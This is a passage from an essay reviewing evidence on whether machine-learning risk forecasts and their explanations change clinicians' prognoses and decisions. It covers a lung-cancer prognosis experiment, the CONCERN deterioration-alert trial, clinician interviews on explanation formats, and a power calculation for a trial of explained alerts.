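Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, examined whether a better forecast changes what doctors do. They gave 51 American cancer specialists descriptions of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The doctors estimated how long each patient would live and decided whether to refer her to palliative care, which relieves symptoms, and whether to discuss her wishes for future treatment. They then read one sentence with a forecast from a hypothetical black-box model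 and answered again.

The share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. How the researchers worded the forecast, which they varied at random, made a large difference:

| Forecast | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| None | 54.9% |
| Comparison with the doctor's other patients, such as "a poor prognosis" | 56.8% |
| Life expectancy in months | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

The improvement shows that doctors accepted the forecast, but not that they could tell whether it was right. The model was accurate by design. For a patient with a reference life expectancy of 21 months, it predicted 18 to 24 months, and any estimate from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, so a doctor could give an accurate estimate just by repeating the forecast.

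Yet the doctors changed only about 1% of their decisions. Parikh and colleagues conclude that predictions without explanations are unlikely to have much effect, and recommend making such models explainable. Their experiment does not support this recommendation, because none of the forecasts came with an explanation. They also mention earlier programmes in which black-box predictions, combined with prompts to doctors, increased palliative care and conversations about future treatment.

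The decisions stayed the same for simpler reasons. Guidelines recommend both palliative care and a conversation about future treatment for all three patients, whatever their life expectancy. Before seeing a forecast, doctors already referred the patient with the worst prognosis 94% of the time. They referred the patient with the best prognosis only 43% of the time, but her forecast of 30 to 40 months gave them little reason to change their minds. The doctors had also just committed to an answer. Explaining the forecast would not have removed any of these obstacles.

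### What reasons might add to an alert

A larger trial than the one in Taiwan also found that a warning system reduced deaths. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) reports the CONCERN trial, in which a model monitored patients using the notes and measurements that nurses entered in their records. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes what appears to be the same trial, which randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems and covered about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

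If nurses record more about patients who worry them, CONCERN may partly detect that worry, much as Epic's model detected doctors' suspicion of infection. The warning can still be useful if it reaches a doctor who isn't yet worried, but the model could be less reliable in hospitals where nurses keep records differently. The trial compared units that had the whole system with units that had none of it, so its result can't show whether seeing reasons for a score made any difference.

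Clinicians do say they want reasons for a prediction. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German professionals who treat heart disease about a prototype that predicts when heart failure will worsen. Most preferred a SHAP chart, the kind of feature list the Portuguese job counsellors saw. They also valued counterfactuals, because they seemed to suggest what would lower the risk.

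That suggestion may be misleading. If a model has learned that patients with a certain blood value deteriorate less often, using a drug to bring another patient to that value will not necessarily protect them. Haas and colleagues warn that clinicians need to interpret counterfactuals carefully before basing treatment on them. The interviews recorded preferences for explanations of a single prediction, and participants did not have to decide how to treat a patient.

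None of these trials randomized whether clinicians received an explanation. The two ECG trials and CONCERN compared having a warning system with having none, and Parikh and colleagues varied only the wording of an unexplained forecast. The Taiwanese trial is good evidence that doctors can save lives using an alert that gives no reasons, at least when their hospital has asked them to take it seriously. It does not show whether they would have saved more if the alert had given reasons.

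A hospital could test whether reasons help by adding them to a random half of its alerts, but it would need many patients to detect an effect on deaths. Suppose 16% of flagged patients die when alerts come without reasons, as in Taiwan, and 15% would die if the alerts included them. Researchers would need about 20,600 flagged patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model flags 9% of inpatients, each group would need about 230,000 inpatients. A smaller trial could measure how quickly staff respond and how often they change a patient's care. It should measure both separately for correct alerts and false alarms, because reasons that make staff act on every alert would also lead to more unnecessary treatment.
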